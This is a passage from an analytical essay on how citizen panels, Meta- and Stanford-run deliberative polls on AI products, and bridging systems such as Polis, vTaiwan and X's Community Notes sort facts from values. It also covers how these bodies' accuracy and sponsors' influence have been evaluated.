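| In countries that began requiring labels, "food prices did not go up" | Factual, if it means that labels didn't raise prices | A comparison that rules out other causes |
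| Labels would allow "more informed buying decisions" | Mixed | Evidence about shoppers, plus a view on which information matters |
| If shops are going to sell engineered salmon, "we should label them" | Value judgment | Argument about what shoppers are owed |

Gastil and colleagues rightly objected that the sentence about salmon is a policy recommendation in favour of the measure, while voters expect the findings to contain only verifiable claims. It is strange that a supermajority of the panel endorsed the sentence, since the panel opposed the measure by 11 votes to 9. The confusion about the voting may explain this.

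The evaluators also counted one factual error, in a finding that said "labeling foods as non-GM will require oversight costs". The measure didn't require anyone to label food as non-GM. This verdict is more debatable, because the sentence may only have meant that sellers of conventional food would have to pay to show that they needed no label. The finding begins by mentioning "these costs", but the finding above it is the one about salmon, so the sentence probably came from a longer passage. Voters could easily have misread it as the evaluators feared.

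The evaluators did not list the claim about food prices as an error, although the two campaigns disagreed about costs. Consumers Union, which supported labelling, hired two economists to review the research. Dyke and Whelan (2014), in *GE Foods Labeling Cost Study Findings*, reported that opponents cited studies that estimated high costs and supporters cited studies that estimated low ones. The panel had in effect presented one side's position as a finding. Most of the panel seems to have been unconvinced, since Willamette Week's *Citizen Panel Narrowly Votes 'No' GMO Labelling Measure* reported that the 11 opponents expected compliance costs to raise food prices.

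A panel in Colorado reviewed a very similar proposal about two weeks later and heard some of the same advocates. It left out the claim about prices abroad and found instead that record-keeping and handling "may increase costs for farmers, food producers and consumers". The Colorado panel supported labelling, also by 11 to 9. Both findings about cost could be true, but they would give voters opposite impressions, and which one voters got depended on which twenty people served on the panel.

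Oregon rejected Measure 92 by 837 votes out of 1.5 million, according to Perkins Coie's *Oregon GMO Labeling Initiative Fails After Recount*. It would have passed if 419 opponents had voted the other way. Gastil and his co-authors think the panel's statement may have been decisive, but with a margin that small, almost any other influence may have been too. Their survey experiment found no net effect of the statement on how people planned to vote on the measure, though the experiment was far too small to detect a shift of a few hundred votes.

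### Checking the citizens' work

For their 2015 evaluation, the same researchers checked each claim in all nine statements written since 2010 against the text of the measure, the evidence the panel had heard and other public information. On average, 98 per cent of sentences had no errors. Five statements had none, and the one on Measure 92 scored lowest, at 91.3 per cent.

These are good results for people who usually knew little about the subject a week earlier. But a panel could agree on a claim and still be wrong. In 2012 all 24 members of a panel on private casinos agreed that 25 cents of every dollar of casino revenue would go to the state lottery. The correct figure was 20 cents, because the lottery would get only four-fifths of the state's 25 per cent share.

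Panelists can also vote on a fact according to their view of the measure. In 2010 a panel opposed longer mandatory prison sentences by 21 to 3. Twenty-one members also agreed with the finding that such sentences had not proven a significant deterrent to sex crimes or drunk driving. The three supporters wrote in their own section that statistics showed mandatory sentences reducing violent crime. Both claims could be right, since prison also prevents crime by confining offenders. The evaluators gave this statement 100 per cent. A supermajority rule protects a minority's view of the facts only when the minority is large enough to block a finding.

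The score doesn't measure slant either. The 2014 panel in Jackson County, Oregon, which reviewed a ban on growing genetically engineered crops, scored 97.5 per cent. Its first finding was that the ban "protects family farmers from serious risk" of contamination by pollen that "large out-of-state chemical corporations" control. In the whole statement, the evaluators objected only to the word "frivolous" in an argument against the ban, because the ban would not have authorised lawsuits without a legal basis.

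The evaluators made at least one doubtful classification themselves. A panel in Phoenix, Arizona, found that a pension reform "should end the practice of pension spiking", in which employees add extra pay to the salary that determines their pension. The evaluators called this a policy prescription, but "should" almost certainly means "will probably" here, which makes the sentence a prediction.

The Phoenix panel also handled projections well. One finding put the reform's cost to taxpayers at $350 million, and the next put the savings at up to $500 million. The panel named the source of each figure and explained that the cost figure came from a review that expected legal challenges to all but one section, while the savings figure covered the whole proposal.

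### Do voters accept facts that don't suit them?

Even an accurate statement won't help much if voters believe only the parts that favour their side. In *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Kristinn Már Ársælsson (publishing as Kristinn Már) and John Gastil argued that a citizen panel's findings can make voters want to get the facts right instead of defending what they already believe. They tested this with a survey experiment during an election. Summarising the study in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (2025), they wrote that readers whose beliefs had been less accurate improved more. If readers had mainly been protecting their existing beliefs, those with the most to correct should have learned least.

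In one such experiment, a survey on Measure 92, researchers randomly assigned Oregon voters who had not yet seen the pamphlet to read the statement or to read nothing. Both groups then judged whether eight claims were true or false. One true claim was that the labelling rules did not apply to alcohol or restaurant food. The 146 people who read the statement got 56 per cent right, and the 173 who read nothing got 39 per cent.

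The researchers included true and false claims that helped each side. After reading the statement, both supporters and opponents of labelling accepted more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones, including claims that were awkward for their own side. They were still more willing to accept a true claim when it suited them. Readers mostly became more unsure about the false claims and seldom rejected them outright.

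*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) pools experiments on thirteen reviews in five states, covering 10,872 registered voters and 82 claims. Each answer got a score from −2, for a confident mistake, to +2, for a confident correct answer. Voters who hadn't read the panel's statement answered 44 per cent of questions correctly, and reading it raised that share by about 10 points. (The paper also gives a figure of about 60 per cent for readers, which doesn't fit a 10-point gain.) Knowledge improved on every issue except the 2010 measure on mandatory prison sentences.

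The benefit varied by claim. Readers did significantly better on 33 of the 69 claims with enough answers to analyse, significantly worse on 3, and showed no clear difference on the rest. After a correction for the number of tests, 21 of the improvements remained significant and none of the declines did.

Democrats and Republicans gained about equally from the statement. The researchers also looked separately at 18 claims about food labelling in Oregon and Colorado, because an average could hide each party learning only the facts it liked. Democrats started out more accurate on three of the claims. Republicans gained more from the statement on one of those three, but this difference was not statistically significant after the correction either.

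So there is fairly good evidence that party didn't stop people from learning, but only weak evidence that the statements made them care more about accuracy. The test was also easy, because without the statement Democrats averaged 0.18 on the four-point range and Republicans 0.13, which left people hardly any partisan gap to defend through motivated reasoning. Ársælsson and Gastil acknowledge that the panels mostly dealt with technical questions and seldom with morally contentious ones. A statement on abortion or immigration would be a much harder test.

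Their reanalysis did find a small difference between ethnic groups. Reading the statement raised the share of confident correct answers by about 10 points among white voters and 7 among Hispanic voters. Education made no difference to how much people gained.

### Who marked the answers

The researchers took the claims from the statements and decided which answers were correct. This hardly matters for a question about whether alcohol is exempt, because anyone can check the text of the measure. It would matter more for a disputed finding, such as the one about food prices abroad, as it did for the 2019 question about the number of undocumented immigrants.

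The choice of questions also affects how large the gains look. People answered within minutes of reading, so the experiments partly tested whether they remembered a page they had just seen. The questions also favour the citizens' page over the official voter guide, which may not mention the same facts. In the pooled study, people who read only the citizens' page answered 50 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 44 per cent for people who read only the official guide. Some of that gap may come from the questions. A fairer comparison would use questions written by outside specialists before the panel met, including some about facts the panel might miss.

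The result on motivated reasoning still partly holds, since voters did accept unwelcome claims that anyone could verify. But a test based on the panel's own selection of facts can't detect a bias in that selection, and the selection may affect votes. In Jackson County, 75 per cent of people who read the statement supported the ban on engineered crops, compared with 63 per cent of those who didn't. The readers knew more, and their answers about how to trade off competing values had not changed. Good information could have produced this pattern by helping people apply their values, but so could the slanted finding about family farmers.

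The order of the arguments on the page also affected how readers rated them. When the arguments for the ban came first, 63 per cent of readers rated the arguments against it as weak. When the arguments against came first, 61 per cent rated them as strong. The order did not significantly change how people voted, but its effect on ratings supports the Korean organisers' decision to reverse the chapter order in half of their sourcebooks.

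### A law without steady funding

The review is still part of Oregon law, but the state has never funded it permanently, so panels can meet only when somebody pays for them. Ársælsson and Gastil reanalysed thirteen panels. The last statewide Oregon panel in that group met in 2016 to study a tax on companies' gross receipts, and the three from 2018 met in the Portland area, Massachusetts and California. Organisers have also tried the method in Switzerland and Finland.

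In a 2014 telephone survey, 70 per cent of Oregon voters who gave an answer preferred private funding for one or two reviews per election to state funding for a review of every statewide measure. But private funding may create a problem of trust. When researchers asked Oregon voters in a separate online survey what they would need to know before trusting a statement, their first choice was who had funded the review.

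## Deliberative polls on AI paid for by AI companies

Since 2022, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has worked with technology companies to run deliberative polls on their products. Meta has sponsored most of these polls, which it calls Community Forums. According to Democracy Technologies, an online magazine that observed the 2023 forum, no private company had started a deliberative poll about its own products before.

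Meta has a commercial interest in AI, unlike the foundation that helped pay for the American budget forums, which was promoting a cause. Dawn's *Meta plans AI pendant, 'wearables for work' in hardware boost* (2026) describes Meta's plan to reverse losses in its hardware division by offering many more AI glasses. Six months earlier, Meta had asked a sample of the public who should make the rules for such glasses.

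Four of the forums have been about AI.

| Forum | Companies | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, October 2023 | Meta | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Chatbots may use past conversations if users know about it |
| AI agents, October 2024 | Meta | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Agents may personalise their help if users stay informed and in control |
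| AI wearables, November 2025 | Meta | 319 in the United States, 250 in India | Wearers should control what their glasses record |
| AI agents, November 2025 | Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal | 503 in India and the United States | Agents suit low-risk tasks, and riskier ones need safeguards |

The last forum in the table is the Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum, which DoorDash and Microsoft joined after the other four companies. Its topic was AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial matters but became more open to it if the user had to give final approval.

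### What changed in 2025

The clearest American result on wearables was about recording. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that support for glasses that record only when the wearer tells them to rose from 72.5 to 85.5 per cent. Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent. (The Lab's announcement gives the American sample as 300, but its results report counts 319.)

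Some of the other increases are less impressive than they look. The share who thought people should decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public rose from 59.2 to 67.9 per cent, but the share with no opinion fell by 9 percentage points. The average rating rose by only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, a change that could be due to chance. Indian participants slightly preferred to let governments decide, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab.

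A control group answered both surveys, but the American report compares it with the participants only before the event, so readers can't tell how much opinion would have changed anyway. The report on the 2023 forum, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), compared both groups' changes in opinion on 36 proposals in four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. The changes differed significantly between the groups in 30 of these, including only 4 of the 36 American ones. Chance alone would produce about 7 significant differences in 144 comparisons, so the forum did change some opinions, but it left most roughly where they were.

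### What the briefings treated as background

The wearables briefing defined AI wearables and "frontier AI" (the most advanced models), described the technology's uses and limitations, and set out proposals with arguments for and against each. It therefore presented uses and technical limitations as background, and left participants to weigh the trade-offs between proposals, such as convenience against privacy. Neither the wearables report nor the chatbot report reproduces its briefing, so readers can't check the wording as they could with the Korean reactor sourcebook.

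The survey questions show more of how the organisers sorted claims. These examples come from the 2023 forum.

| Words in the questionnaire | Presented as | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| What it means when chatbots "have hallucinations" | Knowledge question | Factual: the usual meaning of a technical term |
| "What are some of the challenges of using AI Chatbots?" | Knowledge question | Mixed: someone has to decide what counts as a challenge |
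| Chatbots "replicate biases that exist in the data they were trained on" | Statement to agree or disagree with | Factual |
| Chatbots should use past conversations "to offer the best user experience" | Policy proposal | Mixed: a recommendation that assumes a benefit |

The briefing contained the answers to all the knowledge questions, so it must have presented some risks as background. But the organisers were inconsistent about what they treated as fact. They tested whether people knew that a hallucination is a false answer that a chatbot presents as true, yet they also asked whether people agreed that chatbots may "provide incorrect responses". This second question treated the claim as a matter of opinion, although by 2023 nobody who had studied chatbots seriously disputed it.

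Several of the proposals assumed a benefit in passing. One would let chatbots use people's emotional cues to "offer the greatest potential support". None of the 36 mentioned what a company might gain, such as more time spent with its chatbot. An opponent might have worded the proposal as letting chatbots use emotional cues to keep people talking, and both descriptions could be true of the same feature.

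The wearables survey did something similar in its questions about sharing data for AI research. One item asked whether people would share personal financial data "to help me manage finances and investments, or complete my tax return". The American report's introduction says participants considered the trade-offs of sharing data, but the report has no section on these questions. It gives only a few post-deliberation averages, in a table comparing city, suburban and rural participants. This omission is strange, even if the reason is innocent, because data sharing matters a great deal to the sponsor.

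The proposals on who should decide were also written from the wearer's point of view. The most popular one for public places was that "people should decide for themselves" how to use AI glasses, where "people" means the wearers. No proposal gave a say to those being filmed. Some participants objected that constant recording disrespects others who may not want to be recorded.

### Facts that only the company has

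Meta, the sponsor, says it develops the educational materials with the Lab and other outside experts. Neither results report says who supplied the facts about how Meta's products work. Participants worried that someone could leak or misuse recordings from the glasses. That risk depends partly on how long Meta keeps recordings and which employees can see them. An outside reviewer can judge whether a definition of "wearable" is fair, but would probably have to ask Meta how it stores data. Critics of the Korean reactors had the same difficulty with the state power company.

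Participants learned little about how the technology works. After the wearables forum, 78.7 per cent of American participants could identify frontier AI, up from 51.2 per cent. But only 13.4 per cent knew what kind of data large language models use, compared with 12 per cent before, even though the forum was partly about data.

More than half of the American participants also used a chatbot that the Lab had loaded only with the briefing. It would not answer questions on other subjects. This is a sensible way to stop a chatbot from inventing facts, but participants who asked it for more information could get only what was already in the briefing.

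### Who reviewed the materials

Chang and colleagues call the advisory committee that vetted the 2023 forum's briefing "distinguished" but don't name its members. The American report on wearables does the same, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) report on the Indian forum credits a similar committee. The organisers of America in One Room could at least point to 15 advisers from across the political spectrum. Without knowing who was on a committee, readers can't judge whether it was independent of Meta or included anyone hostile to AI glasses.

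The Industry-Wide Forum was more open about its reviewers. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names several of them, including academics from two Indian institutions, the digital rights campaign group Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI. The Collective Intelligence Project also advised the group of companies behind the forum, and its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* says it convened the forum with them. Its reviewers may well have been strict, but they were checking a project their organisation had helped to set up.

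In the Meta forums on chatbots and wearables, many of the experts who answered participants' questions came from the advisory committee that had reviewed the briefing. Meta makes the panellists responsible for correcting any misinformation in the discussions. If the committee had missed a mistake in the briefing, some of the same people would have been responsible for correcting it.

### Do people like AI more once they know more?

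In all ten national samples from the Meta forums of 2023 to 2025, the share of people who said AI had a positive effect on their lives rose after deliberation. The increases ranged from 1 percentage point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. In the United States, the share rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent in 2023 and from 38.2 to 47.2 per cent in 2025. The 2025 group was therefore less positive after deliberating than the 2023 group had been before. Siu, the Lab's associate director, said the 2023 increases showed the value of informed discussion, but neither report compares the increases with changes in the control group.

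An experiment on AI in government found a similar effect and did use a control group. Sveinung Arnesen, Troy Saghaug Broderstad, Mikael Poul Johannesson, Fishkin and Siu held a deliberative poll on using AI to help decide where refugees should settle, to run a welfare-to-work programme and to decide on parole. Participants were more supportive of these uses overall once they knew more about them. Stanford CDDRL, the centre that houses the Lab, summarises the study. The abstract does not give the size of the change.

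Better information may have changed participants' minds. Someone who imagines a computer ranking refugees may be relieved to learn that it suggests towns where they are likely to find work. But the choice of examples may also explain the result, because people who had spent the same time on facial recognition by the police might have become more hostile. Comparison with the control group can't show which explanation is right, since its members received neither the information nor the examples. The researchers would have had to give different examples to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' opinions.

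The researchers' inclusion of parole is some evidence that they didn't pick only flattering cases. Software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend is one of the most criticised uses of algorithms in government.

Meta's forums provide some indirect evidence for both explanations. Participants did not become more favourable to almost everything a company might want to do, although one would expect that if the briefings had simply been advertising. Average support for chatbots using past conversations without telling the user fell relative to the control group by 1.1 points in Brazil, 0.6 in the United States and 0.5 in Spain, on a scale from 0 to 10. American agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57.3 to 69 per cent. In 2025, fewer Americans thought after deliberating that AI glasses would help them do what they need to do at work. These results fit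 the view that people learned something and applied it.

The warmer general view of AI is harder to attribute to information. In the 2025 American forum that view rose by 9 points, while knowledge of what data the models use hardly improved and knowledge of how they learn rose by only 7 points. Participants mostly learned what the products are and what people use them for, and the organisers chose which uses to present. Some participants had also tried the technology themselves. In 2023 the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or something like it rose from 59.5 to 71.3 per cent between the two surveys. So the examples, or familiarity with the technology, probably explain more of the general warmth, while information probably explains more of the change on specific proposals.

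### Criticism of the sponsor's role

Critics usually focus on who sets the agenda. In 2023, Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the topics with Stanford, and Meta chose the countries. Canning Malkin, an independent researcher who has studied agenda-setting in citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that governments, too, limit what a deliberation can conclude before anyone selects the experts or participants. The magazine added that companies make the problem harder because they are less accountable to the public.

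The sponsors also want more from the forums than advice. When the Lab announced the Industry-Wide Forum, it said the forum would improve "product market fit" and help build "trust and legitimacy with users", according to Stanford CDDRL. A company can want honest answers because it loses money on products people dislike. But companies that use a forum to build trust in themselves also have a reason to avoid questions that might damage that trust, such as whether they should be developing a product at all.

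The organisers can point to several safeguards. Stanford runs the events and publishes the results, and outsiders review the briefings. Stanford's software moderates the small groups, so no Meta employee can steer them. The software manages the speaking queue, encourages quiet people to talk and introduces each proposal. Over 90 per cent of the American participants in the wearables forum said the platform gave everyone a chance to take part, but 20 per cent said it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Some of that 20 per cent may have meant its prompts to consider opposing arguments, which is what a moderator should do.

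Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* describes further changes that the Lab and Meta promised after the 2024 forum. Meta would disclose more about how it used the results and support independent researchers who wanted to evaluate the data. The Lab would hold calls with past participants to explain what had happened. Meta's AI experts had also begun helping the Lab study how AI could improve the deliberations, for example by identifying themes in the discussions as they happen, which makes the moderation a little less separate from the sponsor.

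None of these safeguards covers the choice of questions. The Lab could let an outside group, perhaps one that opposes the product, add a few proposals to each survey. It could also, at almost no cost, publish the full briefing, name the reviewers, and identify which facts came from the company.

### What Meta did with the answers

Meta did not commit in advance to act on the results of its 2023 forum. Before the forum, Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) said only that the principles participants favoured "could" help inform its systems. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, told Democracy Technologies it was understandable that people wanted to see whether a company was truly committed to using the results. When the results came out, Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) said its teams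 were reviewing them.

Meta has since been more specific in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026. It says the results guided features such as user notifications, shaped its strategy on what chatbots remember, and helped persuade a team to give AI agents a more neutral default style. It also says the earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality played a direct role in adding "mute assist", a form of automatic speech detection, to its virtual worlds. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* says only that the product teams receive briefings on the work.

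All of this evidence comes from Meta. Mute assist is the most convincing example because it is a specific feature and anyone can check that it exists, though they can't check whether Meta would have added it anyway. Meta doesn't mention dropping any plan because participants disliked it.

Meta's account of chatbot memory is also selective. The poll included 36 proposals, and with that many a company can usually find one that supports what it already wants to do. Meta reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users are aware of it. Depending on the country, 74 to 84 per cent of participants supported this, but more, 78 to 88 per cent, supported a version in which users could also see and delete their chat history. Majorities in all four countries also wanted chatbots to prioritise standard answers that don't rely on user data, which is hard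 to reconcile with either proposal.

The summaries of the 2024 forum differ in a similar way. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* takes the results as broad support, within limits, for "a vision for personalized AI". Stanford CDDRL's summary emphasizes transparency and consent more, and adds that participants were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if users could not see what the agents were doing.

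## Polis, vTaiwan and Community Notes: agreement between opposed groups as the test

Some online systems have no advisory group and instead rank statements by their users' votes. A simple majority vote would favour the largest camp, so these systems look for statements endorsed by people who usually disagree, which designers call bridging.

Polis is free software for large online discussions. Governments in Taiwan, Finland and elsewhere have used it, and Anthropic has used it to collect rules for an AI model. Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, write short corrections that appear under misleading posts. Neither system uses experts to decide which statements are true.

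### How Polis scores a statement

Polis participants write statements of fewer than 140 characters, according to *Participants*, a help page from The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis. They vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, but can't reply to them. The software then draws a map on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides the map into opinion groups.

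It ranks statements by a measure that The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines. For each group, the software adds 1 to the number of agreements, adds 2 to the number of votes, and divides the first figure by the second. It then multiplies the results for all the groups:

score = product over all groups of (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added numbers give a statement with no votes a neutral value of one half in each group and keep the first few votes from having too much effect. With two groups of 100 voters, the formula gives these scores.

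| Agreements in group A | Agreements in group B | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 81/102 × 71/102 | 0.55 |
| 95 | 10 | 96/102 × 11/102 | 0.10 |
| 70 | 70 | 71/102 × 71/102 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 40 | 101/102 × 41/102 | 0.40 |

The last two statements have 140 supporters each, but the one with evenly spread support scores higher. The statement with 95 and 10 agreements scores lowest, and would still do so if it were a correct figure that group B found embarrassing.

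A small group can block a statement, which the designers intended as protection against the tyranny of the majority. If a third group of ten people joined and only one of them agreed with the first statement, that statement's score would fall from 0.55 to 0.09.

The Computational Democracy Project also warns that the score can vary a lot with how the software forms the groups. Suppose other issues had divided the same 200 people differently, so that one group had 53 supporters of the second statement and the other had 52. The statement would then score 0.28 instead of 0.10, although nobody had changed their vote on it.

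Another reason the formula suits opinions better than facts is that a "pass" adds to the number of votes but not to the agreements, so it lowers the score exactly as much as a "disagree". Someone who passes because they don't know whether a factual claim is true therefore lowers its score.

### What moderators may remove

Polis doesn't mark statements as factual or evaluative. The organiser of a discussion can reject statements, and by default no statement appears until the organiser accepts it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* advises organisers to reject spam, irrelevant remarks, duplicates and statements that contain more than one idea, but doesn't tell them to check whether a statement is true.

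The advice about multiple ideas helps to separate facts from values. If somebody writes that rents have doubled and the city should therefore cap them, a moderator can split this into two statements, so participants can accept the figure without accepting the cap. The advice about duplicates can have the opposite effect. The guide's example is rejecting "Traffic management has been really bad" as a duplicate if "We need better traffic management" is already there. But the first is a judgment about the past and the second is a recommendation, and a person could think traffic is managed well and still want improvements.

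Organisers can add their own rules. At least one has banned misinformation from a Polis discussion, which means the moderator has to judge what is false without an advisory group. Participants aren't told whether a moderator has rejected their statement, but organisers who publish the full data reveal every rejection.

### vTaiwan and the Uber dispute

In Taiwan, the organisers of vTaiwan tried to settle the facts before people gave their opinions. Volunteers from g0v, a community of programmers interested in open government, built vTaiwan at a minister's request after the student protests of 2014. They borrowed a meeting technique in which people discuss the facts first, then their feelings, then proposals and then decisions. They used Polis for the second stage, feelings.

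In 2015 vTaiwan used Polis to discuss UberX, a service in which drivers without professional licences carried passengers in private cars. Taxi drivers called this unfair competition, and the transport ministry considered it illegal. The facts came from the regulators and the parties to the dispute. The ministries explained the law and answered questions online, while Uber and the taxi companies gave their own accounts.

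Uber had registered in Taiwan as an information service, but the authorities regarded it as a transport business. Both sides knew what the app did, so their dispute was mostly about definitions. Whether Uber's insurance covered passengers was a factual question, but only Uber could produce the policy.

The Polis vote ran for about four weeks that summer. Participants divided mainly into people who liked Uber and people who wanted the government to stop or strictly regulate it. A statement needed support from both groups to rank highly, so participants had a reason to write ones their opponents could accept. About 95 per cent eventually agreed that the government should use the occasion to make the taxi industry improve its service.

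That statement is a recommendation, and bridging is a sensible way to find recommendations that a divided public can accept. But bridging could not have established whether Uber's passengers were insured. Someone would have had to check the policy even if 95 per cent of participants had agreed that they were insured.

Officials then discussed the results with Uber, taxi companies and academics in a meeting broadcast online, and Uber offered to show the government its policy. In 2016 the government created a new category of taxi that passengers book through an app. Uber stayed outside the scheme at first. After parliament raised the maximum fine for illegal services, Uber suspended its service in February 2017 and returned two months later with cars from licensed rental companies.

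The organisers of vTaiwan say that 80 per cent of the 26 issues discussed there led to government action, but nobody knows how often the government would have acted without vTaiwan.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes on X deals mainly with factual claims. Twitter started it in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". At first a note needed 84 per cent of its ratings to be "helpful", a rule that an organised group could exploit by voting together. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) documents Twitter's switch to a bridging rule in March 2022.

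Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version. The software predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average and i_u measures how generous the rater is. The factors f_u and f_n place the viewpoints of the rater and the note on a line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. Any support these terms don't explain goes into i_n, the note's own helpfulness. The software estimates all these numbers together by searching for the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, without any labels for who is liberal or conservative.

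Twitter showed a note to the public if i_n was at least 0.40 and marked it unhelpful if i_n was −0.08 or lower. Notes with values in between needed more ratings. X has since added more models and checks, but i_n remains central.

An invented example shows why a note that only one camp likes will fail. Suppose the overall average is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and they split into two equal camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1.

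If everybody rates a note helpful, differences in viewpoint don't explain the ratings, so i_n is about 0.5 and the note appears. If one camp rates it helpful and the other unhelpful, a note viewpoint of 0.5 explains every rating (0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for one camp and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the other), so i_n is zero and the note doesn't appear.

If only one camp has rated a note, always as helpful, the ratings fit a good note and a partisan note equally well. The software penalises large values when it fits the model, and the penalty is five times heavier for i_n than for the viewpoint, so it attributes most of the support to viewpoint. In this example i_n is about 0.08, and the note still needs ratings from the other camp.

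The original system also dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdict less than two thirds of the time, and people who had written too many unpopular notes. These filters removed roughly half of the raters. They kept out careless and malicious people, but they would also have removed anyone who was often right when most others were wrong.

### Are the published notes accurate?

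Community Notes raters judge whether a note is helpful, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true. Wojcik and colleagues warned that large groups might endorse a misleading note because it fitted what they already believed.

In the best-known check, researchers found that 97 per cent of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. But volunteers writing about vaccines can cite a great deal of material published by medical authorities. Notes about a war or a disputed vote may be less reliable. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, say only that helpful notes tend to be accurate in at least some fields, and they point out that bridging does not address bias by omission.

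The notes change what people believe. In an April 2022 survey experiment with Twitter users, people who saw a well-rated note were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the main claim of a misleading post. However, the notes had no clear effect on whether people called the post "accurate". Wojcik and colleagues suspect that many readers accepted the correction but still felt that the post expressed a larger truth. If so, the survey used the word "accurate" to ask about two things those readers judged separately, the factual claim and the broader message.

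### Most notes never appear

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 2.3 million notes with at least five ratings each and found that X had published 10.85 per cent of them. The share depended heavily on the topic.

| Topic | Share of notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
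| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Many unpublished notes should stay unpublished because they are wrong, badly sourced or attached to posts that need no correction, but some are good. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong et al., 2025) simulated the system with artificial notes of known quality. When every rater rated every note, the software suppressed only 1.3 per cent of the helpful ones. With fewer ratings per note and more realistic raters, it suppressed over 40 per cent.

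In 2026, for example, an influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press's website as it updated results in the Los Angeles mayoral election, and presented the changing numbers as evidence of fraud. The news agency, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed the story, and both people and AI systems wrote notes. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that none of the notes passed. How a news agency updates a running total is a matter of fact, but a large camp had a strong motive to reject the explanation.

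It probably wasn't an isolated case. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined posts with false claims about the 2026 midterm elections and found no note on 93.1 per cent of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). NewsGuard chose the claims and judged them false, so a critic of professional fact-checkers could dispute the exact figure, but could hardly deny that most false posts about the elections had no note.

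Placing raters on a single line of viewpoints may cause some of these failures. Two conservatives can disagree about whether to trust health agencies, and a note they both endorse has overcome a real disagreement. The software places them at about the same point, so it doesn't count this as agreement between opponents. Andreou and Sirivianos gave every rater and note a second coordinate, which they interpret as trust in institutions, and the model predicted ratings better. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that divided raters least on the second coordinate and 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most.

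Adding the trust coordinate wouldn't necessarily get more notes published. If a note needed support from left and right, and from trustful and distrustful raters, even fewer would pass, and the drop would probably be largest for corrections that rely on official sources.

A published note can also disappear, even though the truth of its claim hasn't changed. X keeps updating the scores as new ratings arrive, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that a note can lose its "helpful" status after readers have seen it.

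### Who gets corrected

Elon Musk, who owns X, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have both accused professional fact-checkers of bias against Republicans. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied X's Community Notes, where ordinary users do the fact-checking. They estimated the party leanings of people whose English-language posts received notes between January 2023 and June 2024. Of the posts with a published note, 70 per cent came from Republicans and 30 per cent from Democrats.

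In a random sample of posts, the researchers found more from Democrats than from Republicans, so the difference isn't due to Republicans posting more. They conclude that political bias among raters can't explain it either, and that Republicans do share more misleading posts.

The ratio of 2.3 comes from multiplying two smaller ratios. Volunteers proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republican posts, and those notes were 1.5 times as likely to be published (10.4 per cent against 6.8). The publication ratio deserves more trust because bridging affects only which notes are published. The number of proposals depends on which posts volunteers choose to examine, so a surplus of left-leaning writers could explain some of the gap in proposals even if every published note were correct.

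The second part is harder to dismiss, because raters from both camps had to approve the notes. It may still partly reflect the many weak notes written on prominent Democrats. Volunteers wrote 1,011 notes on posts by Joe Biden, and only 13 were published. So the study is good evidence that bridging doesn't produce equal numbers of corrections for each party, and that professional fact-checkers didn't just invent the imbalance. It is weaker evidence about exactly how much misinformation each side shares.

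### What agreement between opponents is worth

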